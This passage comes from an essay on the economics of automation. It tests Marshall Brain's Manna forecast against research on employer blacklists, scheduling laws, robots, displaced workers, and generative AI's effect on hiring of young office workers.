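Ride-hailing fits Brain's forecast much better. At the end of 2024 Uber had about 31,000 employees and more than 8 million drivers and couriers, or about 260 per employee. Many of the drivers and couriers work only a few hours a week, but no taxi company could have supervised so many people with so few staff. Uber operated from the start without the managers a taxi company would have needed, so there was no mass dismissal of managers.

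### Blacklists and low pay

Brain's wage argument is about employers' market power. In *Manna*, the blacklist makes being fired ruinous, but it keeps pay at the minimum only because employers never need to offer more to attract good workers.

Some employers do share records. American trucking companies must ask a driver's previous employers about the driver's safety record, and many also buy employment histories from a screening firm. The New York Times reported in 2013 that retailers were sharing databases of workers accused of theft, including some who had not been charged with a crime. Uber and Lyft exchange the names of drivers they have removed for the most serious assaults. In Britain, more than 40 construction firms used a secret file on 3,213 people, many of them union activists, until regulators seized it in 2009. These lists badly harmed some of the people on them, but none ranked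 ordinary workers by speed and punctuality, as Manna does.

Pay didn't collapse in trucking either. The median American heavy-truck driver earned about $57,000 in 2024, nearly four times a full-time income at the federal minimum wage. Close monitoring also doesn't force pay down to the minimum. Amazon said in 2025 that its warehouse and delivery staff would earn an average of more than $23 an hour. Only about 1 percent of American hourly workers earned the federal minimum or less in 2023, though many states set a higher minimum.

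Fast food provides a closer test of what happens when employers limit workers' choices. Alan Krueger and Orley Ashenfelter found that 58 percent of large franchise chains had barred their branches from hiring one another's staff. Starting in 2018, Washington State's attorney general pressed chains across the country to drop these rules. Brian Callaci and colleagues estimated in *The Effect of Franchise No-Poaching Restrictions on Worker Earnings* that pay rose by about 4 to 6 percent afterward. So Brain was right that employers can hold down pay by closing off other jobs. The effect was modest because a cook at one chain could still go to another, and a blacklist covering every employer would hold pay down more.

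Employers can also share information about pay. In 2022 three American poultry companies agreed to pay $84.8 million to workers after the Justice Department accused them of exchanging wage data to keep pay down. If many employers let the same software recommend wages, they could hold pay down in a similar way without compiling a blacklist.

Software may already be lowering pay in ride-hailing. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. After Uber began varying its pay from trip to trip in 2023, these drivers' average hourly earnings fell from over £22 to just over £19, adjusted for inflation but before costs. The drivers volunteered their data, and the study had no comparison group, so the new system may not account for the whole fall.

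### What the law allows

An American company that collects workers' records and sells them to employers must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act. An employer needs an applicant's permission to get a report and must show it to the applicant before rejecting them because of it. Applicants can dispute errors. The act doesn't cover a former employer describing its own experience with a worker, which is roughly how Manna's exchange works. North Carolina, where the story begins, makes blacklisting a crime but lets employers give a truthful written reason for a dismissal when another employer asks. The state's law would permit part of Brain's system, though probably not the transfer of every restroom-cleaning time.

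California gives workers at larger companies the right to see and correct their data and to stop its sale, but in 2025 its governor vetoed a bill that would have restricted automated dismissals. New York City requires fast-food chains to have a good reason for firing a worker, but most other workers in the city have no such protection (New York City Comptroller, *Open for Business*, 2025).

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026, comes much closer to banning software like Manna. A person must make any decision to close a worker's account, and the worker can demand an explanation. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotions or private conversations. Workers can take their ratings to another platform, so good workers can use a shared record like the one in Brain's story to get better offers. But the directive covers only platforms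 such as Uber. Restaurants and warehouses come under general data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, and the AI Act. The AI Act bans most software that infers workers' emotions from their faces or voices, but software that counts how often they say "please" would probably still be legal.

Scheduling laws have the best evidence behind them. San Francisco passed the first in 2015, and eight other American municipalities and one state followed. The laws typically require large shops and restaurants to give two weeks' notice and to pay for late changes. According to SHRM, an association of personnel managers, researchers found that the laws raised the share of workers getting two weeks' notice by 13 percentage points and cut last-minute changes by 6 points. Harvard Kennedy School reports that notice rose by 25 points in New York, which enforced its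 law strongly, and by 5 in Philadelphia. Schneider, Bruey and Harknett (2026) reviewed the research and found no conclusive evidence that the laws had reduced hours or jobs.

Employers often ignore Fair Workweek laws. When managers sent covered workers home early, fewer than a third of those workers received any of the pay they were owed, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers’ and managers’ experiences with Fair Workweek laws*. The share was about the same in workplaces where no such law applied.

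## What happened to workers whose jobs were automated

Economists have followed telephone operators, areas whose factories installed robots, and the staff of Dutch firms that automated, and compared them with similar people or places that automation had not yet affected. New work usually appeared, but much of it went to people other than those whose jobs had been automated.

"Permanent" can mean three things. A 50-year-old machinist who never earns the old wage again has a permanent loss, even if the machinist's daughter becomes a dentist. A town can stay short of jobs for decades while residents come and go. And a class can be permanent because parents pass their position on to their children, as Myrdal feared. The thesis requires this inherited kind of permanence, which researchers have studied least.

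### Telephone operators

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies what happened when American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches between 1920 and 1940. Before the change, a young woman at a switchboard connected each call by plugging in a wire, and afterwards callers dialled for themselves. A smaller city usually changed over all at once, but similar cities could do so many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, got them in 1939.

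The study compared cities that changed over at different times, using census records for 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which changed over by 1940. The number of young operators in the cities that changed over fell by 50 to 80 percent almost immediately. That eliminated nearly 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which the companies hired.

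Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to find the same operators in the next census, because many of the women had married and changed their names. The table compares operators in cities that changed over with operators in cities that didn't, after adjusting for the outcomes of similar working women in the same neighbourhoods.

| Ten years later | All operators | Aged 26 or over at the start |
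|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | 8 points less likely | 12 to 14 points less likely |
| Working at all | 4 points less likely | 7 points less likely |
| In a lower-paying occupation, if working | 10 points more likely | 6 to 9 points more likely |

Operators who were still working had moved into occupations that paid about 5 percent less than those of operators elsewhere. The average losses were modest partly because many young women of the time left paid work within ten years anyway. Older operators lost more because they were most likely to have stayed in the job, one of the few that offered a woman a career. A very small government survey from 1933 had similar results. Of 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities, 51 had work a year later, many at lower pay and after a period of unemployment.

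Young women who reached working age in the same cities after the change did better. They were later generations, not the operators' own daughters. About 40 percent of them worked, and that share didn't measurably change. More became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, or waitresses, who earned less. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. The youngest women, aged 16 to 20, went mainly into restaurants, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent.

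Feigenbaum and Gross's study is some of the best evidence against the claim that automated jobs are not replaced, but it can't quite rule out that nothing replaced the operator jobs it examined. Automation removed operator jobs equal to 0.66 percent of all the young women studied, and the estimate for their overall employment has a margin of error of about 0.84 percentage points either way. Full replacement is still the best estimate, and Feigenbaum and Gross also found no fall in employment in larger cities or among women aged 26 to 35. Their wage data were too sparse to rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

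Whether new jobs replaced the lost ones also depended on the local economy. Young women's employment did fall after the change in the cities where the Great Depression was most severe. Young white women could also work in offices that often refused to hire Black women, so a group with fewer choices might have done worse.

### Industrial robots in America and Germany

In a more recent study, *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effect of industrial robots on American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They had no count of robots for each area, so they predicted the increase from the area's industries. Suppose a fifth of a town's workers build cars, the rest work in industries without robots, and carmakers nationally add 10 robots per thousand workers. The town's predicted increase would then be 2 robots per thousand workers.

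An American industry might buy robots because it is already in trouble, which would make the robots look more harmful than they are. Acemoglu and Restrepo reduced this problem by using robot adoption in the same industries in Europe, where it was further ahead. The method still fails if something else hurt those industries on both continents. But the areas most exposed to robots had not done worse than others between 1970 and 1990, and the results held after adjusting for trade and other technologies.

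One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's population with a job by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with an area that had no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including some in shops, construction and personal services, which lost business when factory workers had less to spend. Other parts of the country gained from cheaper goods. Allowing for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo put the national loss at 3.3 jobs per robot, though this figure depends on a model of how areas trade with one another. The country added about one robot per thousand workers in the period, so by this estimate robots left roughly two more people in every thousand without a job.

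Germany had many more robots per worker and no overall loss of jobs. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied much the same method to 402 German areas between 1994 and 2014. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 factory jobs, but about two new jobs appeared outside manufacturing. Most of the gain was in services that firms buy from other firms, including computing, security and cleaning. Robots in factories may therefore have created some of the low-wage work that Brain expected robots to take over. The estimates are rough, and by the more cautious of the paper's two margins of error, neither the loss nor the gain is clearly different from zero.

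Most of the lost factory jobs were ones that young people would otherwise have taken. Workers already in the factories became more likely to stay with the same employer, often in a different and better-paid occupation. Dauth and colleagues also followed about 720,000 manufacturing workers for twenty years. They compared a worker in an industry with heavy robot use (the 75th percentile) with one in an industry with light use (the 25th). Over the twenty years, the worker in the heavy-use industry earned less in total by about 9 percent of one year's pay, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. That average combines gains for people who kept their jobs with significant losses for people who had to leave, from which they did not easily recover.

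Labor protections and car exports are both plausible reasons the two countries differed, but a comparison of two countries can't show how much each one matters. German employers find it expensive to dismiss people, which gives them a reason to retrain workers, and the job losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions. Germany also exports many cars. Robots can make a carmaker more competitive abroad, allowing it to sell more and buy more from local firms, and the German gains outside manufacturing did come mainly from robots in the car industry. Acemoglu et al. (2025) also describe the German losses as smaller than the American ones and offset by local growth outside manufacturing.

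*Robots at Work* (2018), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, compared industries across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, and its results were closer to those of the German study. It found that robots raised productivity and did not significantly reduce total hours worked, though low-skilled workers' share of those hours fell. A comparison between industries would largely miss the effects on other local businesses, such as a restaurant near a factory that had cut its staff. The American study includes those effects, which may explain part of the disagreement.

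None of these studies supports the idea that robots removed most jobs. But the American one shows that a local area can go well over a decade without new jobs replacing the ones it lost.

### Dutch firms that automate

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) follows the staff of individual firms as those firms automate, which regional studies can't do. It combines Dutch tax and benefit records with a survey that asks firms what they pay outside specialists for automation. This includes spending by service businesses as well as factories, on things like self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service.

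Firms tend to automate in bursts. The study defined a burst as a year in which a firm spent at least three times its usual share of costs on automation, and found at least one at 10,422 of about 35,600 firms between 2000 and 2016. Firms that automate differ from firms that never do, often because they are growing faster. The study therefore compared workers at a firm that had just automated with workers of similar pay, in the same sector, whose employers would automate five or more years later. Workers in both groups had been with their employer for at least three years.

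Over five years, the average worker at an automating firm lost 9 percent of one year's earnings. An earlier draft, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), puts the loss at 10 percent, or about €4,000, and describes how it arose. Workers became more likely to leave their firms. In the fifth year, 12.5 percent of those still at the firm left, compared with 8.8 percent in the comparison group. Workers spent about 13 more days out of work over the five years, and unemployment insurance and other benefits replaced about 15 percent of the lost pay. A few more people retired early. Daily pay did not clearly fall for those who had jobs.

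These figures are averages for everyone who was at the firm when it automated, including people who stayed and lost nothing. If one worker in ten bore the whole loss, that worker would have lost 90 percent of a year's pay. The loss grew from about 1 percent of annual earnings in the first year to 3 percent in the fifth, the last year the study covered. So the study is good evidence that automation hurts some workers, but it doesn't show whether they eventually recover.

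Older workers, workers with a mid-level education and staff of smaller firms lost more. In the draft, people who had been at the firm for less than three years lost nothing on average. That is mildly reassuring for workers in fast food and shops, where few people stay long, although firms may have hired some of the newer staff with the automation in mind. Hotels and restaurants spent less on automation than any other sector, at about €245 per worker a year.

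Workers' outcomes seem to depend on the type of employer. *Post-Automation Workforce Dynamics in (Non-)Multinationals* (Roesch, 2024) found that bursts of automation in the Netherlands led to a separation rate of 24 percent at multinationals and 11 percent at domestic firms. Pay rose by 2 percent for those who stayed at multinationals and fell by 1.4 percent for those who stayed at domestic firms, mostly among the less educated.

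A firm's automation can also hurt workers at other firms. Daron Acemoglu, Hans Koster and Ceren Ozgen found in *Robots and Workers* (2023) that Dutch firms grew after adopting robots while their competitors shrank, and that blue-collar workers in easily replaced jobs were worse off at both. The Bessen study used workers at firms that had not yet automated as its comparison group, so it understates the damage if some of those firms were losing business to rivals that had.

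### Layoffs and lifetime earnings

Much longer records exist for people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, whatever the cause. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, uses Pennsylvania payroll records from 1974 to 1986. It compares people who had spent at least six years with one employer and left while it was cutting much of its workforce with similar workers who kept their jobs. The earnings of those who left began to slip about three years before their departure, dropped sharply when they left, and were still about 25 percent below the expected level six years later.

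The study left out anyone who went a whole calendar year without earnings, so it missed the people who best fit the thesis. On the other hand, Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was an unusually bad place to lose a factory job. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter's *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) covers the whole country and estimates losses over twenty years for men with at least three years in the job, giving less weight to later years. It estimates that a man who lost his job when unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his old earnings, and twice as much if unemployment was above 8 percent. Bessen et al. (2020), in a review for the Brookings Institution, add that people who lose jobs in this way also spend less and have worse health.

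These losses can last for the rest of a working life, so they are strong evidence that individuals can be set back permanently. But most people in these studies were working again for lower pay, and a steelworker earning three-quarters of their old wage is not living on handouts. Low-wage service workers probably lose less because they have less seniority and no high union wage to give up, though they also have smaller savings to live on while they look for work.

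The 25 percent figure does not apply directly to automation. In a mass layoff, hundreds of people with similar skills start looking for work in the same town at once, while automation usually happens more slowly. In *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the Dutch study, Bessen, Goos and colleagues concluded that automation displaced far fewer workers than mass layoffs did.

Swedish records give a better measure of how much workers lose over a career when their occupation slowly declines. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2023), Per-Anders Edin and colleagues followed people from the mid-1980s to 2013. Those whose occupations later shrank earned 2 to 5 percent less in total over those 28 years than similar people whose occupations did not. For the lowest-paid workers in each shrinking occupation, the loss was 8 to 11 percent. New technology was a common reason for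 the decline, though not the only one. Sweden spends heavily on retraining, the policy Myrdal had recommended to Americans, so losses might be larger in a country that spends less.

### Places hit by Chinese imports

American manufacturing towns that faced Chinese competition show how long a place can take to recover. Their losses came from trade, so they are only a comparison for automation, but economists measured exposure to Chinese imports in nearly the same way as exposure to robots. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) that the surge of imports levelled off around 2010, but that in 2019 the areas that had faced the most competition still had lower employment rates and incomes than they would otherwise have had.

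*Places versus People* (2025), by the three economists and two colleagues, followed individual workers through the same period. By 2019 the number of jobs in the affected areas had more than recovered, but the share of residents with a job had not recovered. The new jobs were mostly in health care, education, shops, restaurants and hotels, and often paid badly. They went largely to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. Few former factory workers moved into them, and fewer people than usual left the area. Most of the older workers stayed in the labour force but never made up what they had lost.

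Something similar happened in the cities where automation replaced telephone operators. A city can recover because new workers move in or grow up there, even if the people who lost their jobs don't make up their losses.

Import competition may be harder on a town than automation, because the production itself moves away. A factory that installs robots still pays local taxes and buys from local suppliers, and it may expand. This difference shrinks as the factory employs fewer people, because local shops depend on workers' wages.

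### The children

There is little direct evidence on the children of people who lost work to machines, so the closest substitute is research on fathers who lost their jobs for any reason. *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (2008), by Philip Oreopoulos, Marianne Page and Ann Huff Stevens, uses Canadian tax records to compare children whose fathers lost their jobs when firms closed with children whose fathers had similar incomes beforehand but did not lose their jobs this way. As adults, the children of the displaced fathers earned about 9 percent less and were more likely to receive unemployment benefits or welfare. The poorest families accounted for most of the difference.

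Other studies found much smaller effects. Espen Bratberg, Øivind Anti Nilsen and Kjell Vaage found no significant effect on children's earnings in Norway. Nathaniel Hilger, in *Parental Job Loss and Children's Long-Term Outcomes* (2016), compared American children whose fathers lost a job just before the age of college decisions with children whose fathers lost one just after it. Family income fell steeply, but college attendance and early earnings fell only slightly. Hilger argued that studies of firm closures found larger effects because the families already differed before the closures. But his design can't detect harm that both groups suffered, and it provides little evidence about children who were young when their fathers lost their jobs.

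Even the Canadian figure suggests that the loss fades over generations. Suppose a father's earnings fall by 25 percent, as in Pennsylvania, and his child's by 9 percent, as in Canada. If the loss shrinks in the same proportion again, the grandchild earns about 3 percent less than they would have. That is unfair to the grandchild, but too small a loss to keep the family in a permanent underclass. The calculation assumes that children can find work as good as their parents lost, and it would fail if machines kept taking the jobs that each new generation was moving into.

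The study closest to the thesis, Thor Berger and Per Engzell's *Industrial automation and intergenerational income mobility in the United States* (2022), compared 722 local labour markets rather than individual families. It found that children from poor families were less likely to move up the income ladder if they grew up where more robots were installed, and the effect was clearest for boys. Some of those boys had fathers who lost factory jobs. Others may have suffered because the jobs they would have taken at 18 were gone or because their schools and neighbourhoods had declined. Berger and Engzell could not fully separate these causes, but a boy in such a place could be worse off even if his own parents had not lost jobs to machines.

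## Generative AI and office work

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures or computer code on request. It spread quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of what it does is office work. By mid-2026, American payroll records showed no widespread loss of jobs in the occupations whose work it does best. But employers were hiring fewer people in their early twenties into those occupations, and AI is probably part of the reason.

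A quarter of American businesses were using AI in late 2026, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In computing and publishing, the share was more than 60 percent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year. The share of employees can be higher than the share of businesses because the Census Bureau counts a two-person plumbing firm the same as a bank, and because people often use chatbots before their employer has a policy on them. Only 16 percent of employees used AI every day, and using a chatbot a few times a year replaces little of a person's work.

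### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million workers in total. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026 and together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time staff. It sorts occupations into five groups ranked by exposure to AI, using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

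Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10 percent. For every 100 young workers in 2022, the exposed groups had 89 in June 2026 and the others had 110. That is a gap of 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of young office workers lost their jobs.

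The number of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 percent, which suggests that demand for software or customer service did not simply collapse. The comparison with older workers is imperfect, because a general slowdown in hiring hurts young people looking for a first job more than older workers, who usually have one already. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap between younger and older workers in jobs that don't require a degree. People can enter those jobs before 22, so late entry into the labour market can't be the whole explanation.

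The difference between young people in exposed jobs and those in the least exposed jobs was in hiring. Firms were not dismissing young people in exposed jobs any faster. The rate at which these workers left their employers fell after 2022, at least as much as it did for young people in the least exposed jobs.

The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into those where the user hands over a task and those where the user works through it with Claude's help. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where handing over tasks was common. It fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in this measure, roughly the gap between an average occupation and one that scores higher than five-sixths of the others. Occupations where people mostly worked alongside Claude had no such decline. This difference is some of the better evidence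 that AI is a cause, since higher interest rates would not obviously produce it. However, the evidence relies on Claude to sort the conversations and assumes that one company's users are representative of all AI users.

Base pay hardly changed, and new recruits in exposed jobs started on about the same pay, relative to others, as before. Pay may still have adjusted through bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid office work and which ADP's records leave out.

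### Interest rates, over-hiring and schooling

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Either change could have made it harder for new graduates to find work in 2023, even without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the technology explanation by excluding computer occupations and then technology firms. The results barely changed. They tested other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, adjusting for each possible cause. The table uses firms with records going back to 2018.

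| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference here. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and gives most weight to goods-producing industries, so it may not fully reflect how the 2022 increases affected office work.

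Adjusting for education matters much more, halving the gap. With all three adjustments, the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The payroll data can't show whether adjusting for education is right. If language models are best at what people learn from textbooks, educated occupations shrink because of AI, and the adjustment hides part of the effect. But if students who spent the pandemic studying online left college less prepared, the adjustment correctly removes the effect of a different cause.

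The over-hiring explanation fits the evidence less well. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The end of a hiring boom should have reversed only the 13-point rise. That reversal was complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and relative employment then fell another 17 points. Still, because the decline began before ChatGPT's release, that date is a poor dividing line between the periods with and without AI.

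Remote work remains a serious rival explanation. New recruits learn less when their colleagues are at home, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used job adverts and online professional profiles, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring. But the link survived when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll records.

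ADP's customers also differ from the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in ADP's records but about 2 points in the Census Bureau's large annual survey, and the survey figure could easily be zero. The two sources gave similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They differed in education, health care and public administration, where the survey showed young people in exposed jobs doing better than others. Changes in how the bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference. The decline in ordinary commercial offices therefore looks real, but the 19 percent figure would probably overstate the decline for all young Americans in exposed jobs.

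Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau reached a similar but more tentative conclusion using government records. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), Tucker found that industries exposed to AI hired fewer early-career workers immediately after ChatGPT's release, although some of the decline may have begun earlier.

### Danish workplaces

Danish data show who actually uses AI, which exposure scores don't. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism, office clerical work, software development and teaching.

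About 40 percent of workers had tried chatbots on the job when their employer did nothing to promote them. When the employer encouraged their use, bought a company version and provided training, 93 percent had tried them, and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day.

None of this had affected average pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who adopted chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent in either direction. That was true even of daily users and people who reported large productivity gains. Most users (85 percent) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17 percent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had entirely new tasks, such as checking the AI's output or writing rules for its use. These tasks are a small example of new work appearing as machines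 take over old work, though they went to people who already had jobs.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, much as it did in the United States. But Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut junior hiring more than others, which is evidence against the idea that AI is replacing beginners inside the firms that use it.

This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, but it isn't conclusive. A firm that hasn't adopted chatbots might still put off hiring because it expects to need fewer people, or because a competitor that has adopted them is winning its customers. In either case AI would reduce hiring at firms with and without chatbots, so comparing them would not reveal its effect. The records also stop in December 2024, before most offices had software agents that could carry out a long task alone.

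An American study that also compared firms, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, found the opposite. Firms that adopted generative AI went on to hire fewer junior staff than other firms. The study identified adopters by their job adverts for people with AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that adverts reliably show which firms use chatbots, since ordinary staff can use them without the firm hiring a specialist. But firms that hire specialists to build AI into their operations may be attempting more ambitious changes than firms that only hand out chatbots, so both results could be right.

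### The mix of occupations

The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, looks for AI's effects on the whole American labour force by measuring how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. Suppose clerks fall from 12 to 10 percent of all workers while nurses rise from 8 to 10 percent. Two percent of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix, so the mix has changed by 2 percent. If AI were transforming employment, this number should have grown unusually fast since late 2022.

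It had grown only a little faster than in earlier periods. In October 2025, the lab and the Brookings Institution reported no "discernible disruption", and most of the shifts they did find had begun by 2021, according to Fortune's *The AI jobs apocalypse is not yet upon us* (2025). The result was similar in the lab's analysis of 14 October 2026, which found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

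This is strong evidence against the claim that AI has already displaced workers on a large scale. It is weak evidence about beginners, because there are so few of them. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11 percent fall in employment among those exposed young workers lowers total employment by about 0.6 percent at most, which growth elsewhere can easily hide. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a review of research, reports that Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, had found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the government's household survey.

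### Freelancers

Online freelancers felt the effects sooner than employees. A client who no longer needs a writer can stop posting jobs without having to dismiss anyone.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), by Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, examined more than a million job posts on a freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21 percent compared with posts for work that software was less able to do. Posts for image-making fell by 17 percent after image generators appeared. *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (2025), by Ole Teutloff and colleagues, found that demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent, mostly in jobs lasting a few weeks. Demand for people who could build chatbots nearly tripled, though clients generally wanted fewer beginners.

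Freelancers' earnings fell too, but by less. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou estimated in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024) that freelancers on Upwork in the most affected occupations got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. Excellent past work did not protect freelancers from these losses, and those with the best ratings may have lost more than others.

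That is the reverse of the payroll results, where experienced people did well, probably because a client on Upwork buys a finished article or a working script, which software can now supply. An employer also pays an experienced person to know what the company needs and to notice when something is wrong. Freelancing is therefore a good guide to what happens when AI can do an entire job, but most office jobs involve much more than producing one deliverable.

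### Customer-support agents

When people use AI as an assistant, beginners often gain the most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gradually gave them software that suggested replies during chats, which they could use, edit or ignore. On average, the agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30 percent, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. The software was trained on successful conversations, so its suggestions largely reflected what the best agents already did. Agents with two months' experience who used it did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience.

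Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports a similar result from an experiment with 453 professionals. Those who could use ChatGPT finished a short writing task in about 40 percent less time and produced better work, and the weaker writers caught up somewhat with the stronger ones.

Firms are hiring fewer beginners, although these experiments could suggest that AI makes beginners more attractive to hire. The findings don't really conflict. If 100 call-centre agents each resolve 15 percent more problems an hour and customers have no more problems than before, the company needs only 87 of them. Call centres lose staff quickly, so it can reach that number within a year by not replacing people who leave. The experiment records the productivity gains of the agents who stay, but not the hires the company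 no longer makes.

The technology has also changed. The support agents still dealt with every customer themselves, using an early model that only made suggestions. Newer systems can handle simple requests alone, and those are the requests that beginners used to learn on.

### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. Their report counts about 32 million white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes the findings and quotes the report on the missing workers: "They're not being hired in the first place."

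White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 or so missing jobs are ones that would have appeared if growth had continued. That part of the estimate depends on a trend that could have changed for many reasons, and the researchers mention interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The fall of 700,000 is more reliable, and amounts to about 2 percent of white-collar jobs over three and a half years.

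The report's figures on job adverts show a small change in the same direction. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of adverts for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021. Across the whole economy it had barely changed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. American unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026. The five-year period has several years left, but the decline in entry-level white-collar jobs so far is much smaller than he described.

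### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from looking for layoffs when the change is in hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs faster than others. California is a partial exception. A study of unemployment insurance claims there by Benjamin Hyman and colleagues (2026) found signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed work.

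Even unemployment figures can miss young people who fail to enter an occupation. Official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one doesn't count toward unemployment in any occupation. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed. Dominski and Lee have extended the data in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) to the first half of 2026. They found about 8 percent fewer workers under 30 for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's AI exposure since early 2023, but no rise in unemployment among young people in the clerical and customer-facing jobs that shrank most.

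*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among new graduates in June, July and August 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who had stopped looking but said they wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. The survey contains few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest increase, but the result is hard to reconcile with a collapse in graduate employment.

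In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) measured exposure differently and found larger losses. They scored each college subject by how exposed to AI the occupations its graduates used to enter were. This captures people who never got the job they trained for, whom a study of occupations misses. In the September version, they report that employment soon after college fell by 5 percentage points for the most exposed graduates, and that earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

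Relative and absolute changes are also easy to confuse. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the government's household survey to compare young workers in exposed jobs with young workers in other jobs, and then subtracts the same difference for older workers. The result is a relative decline of about 12 percent, although the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed.

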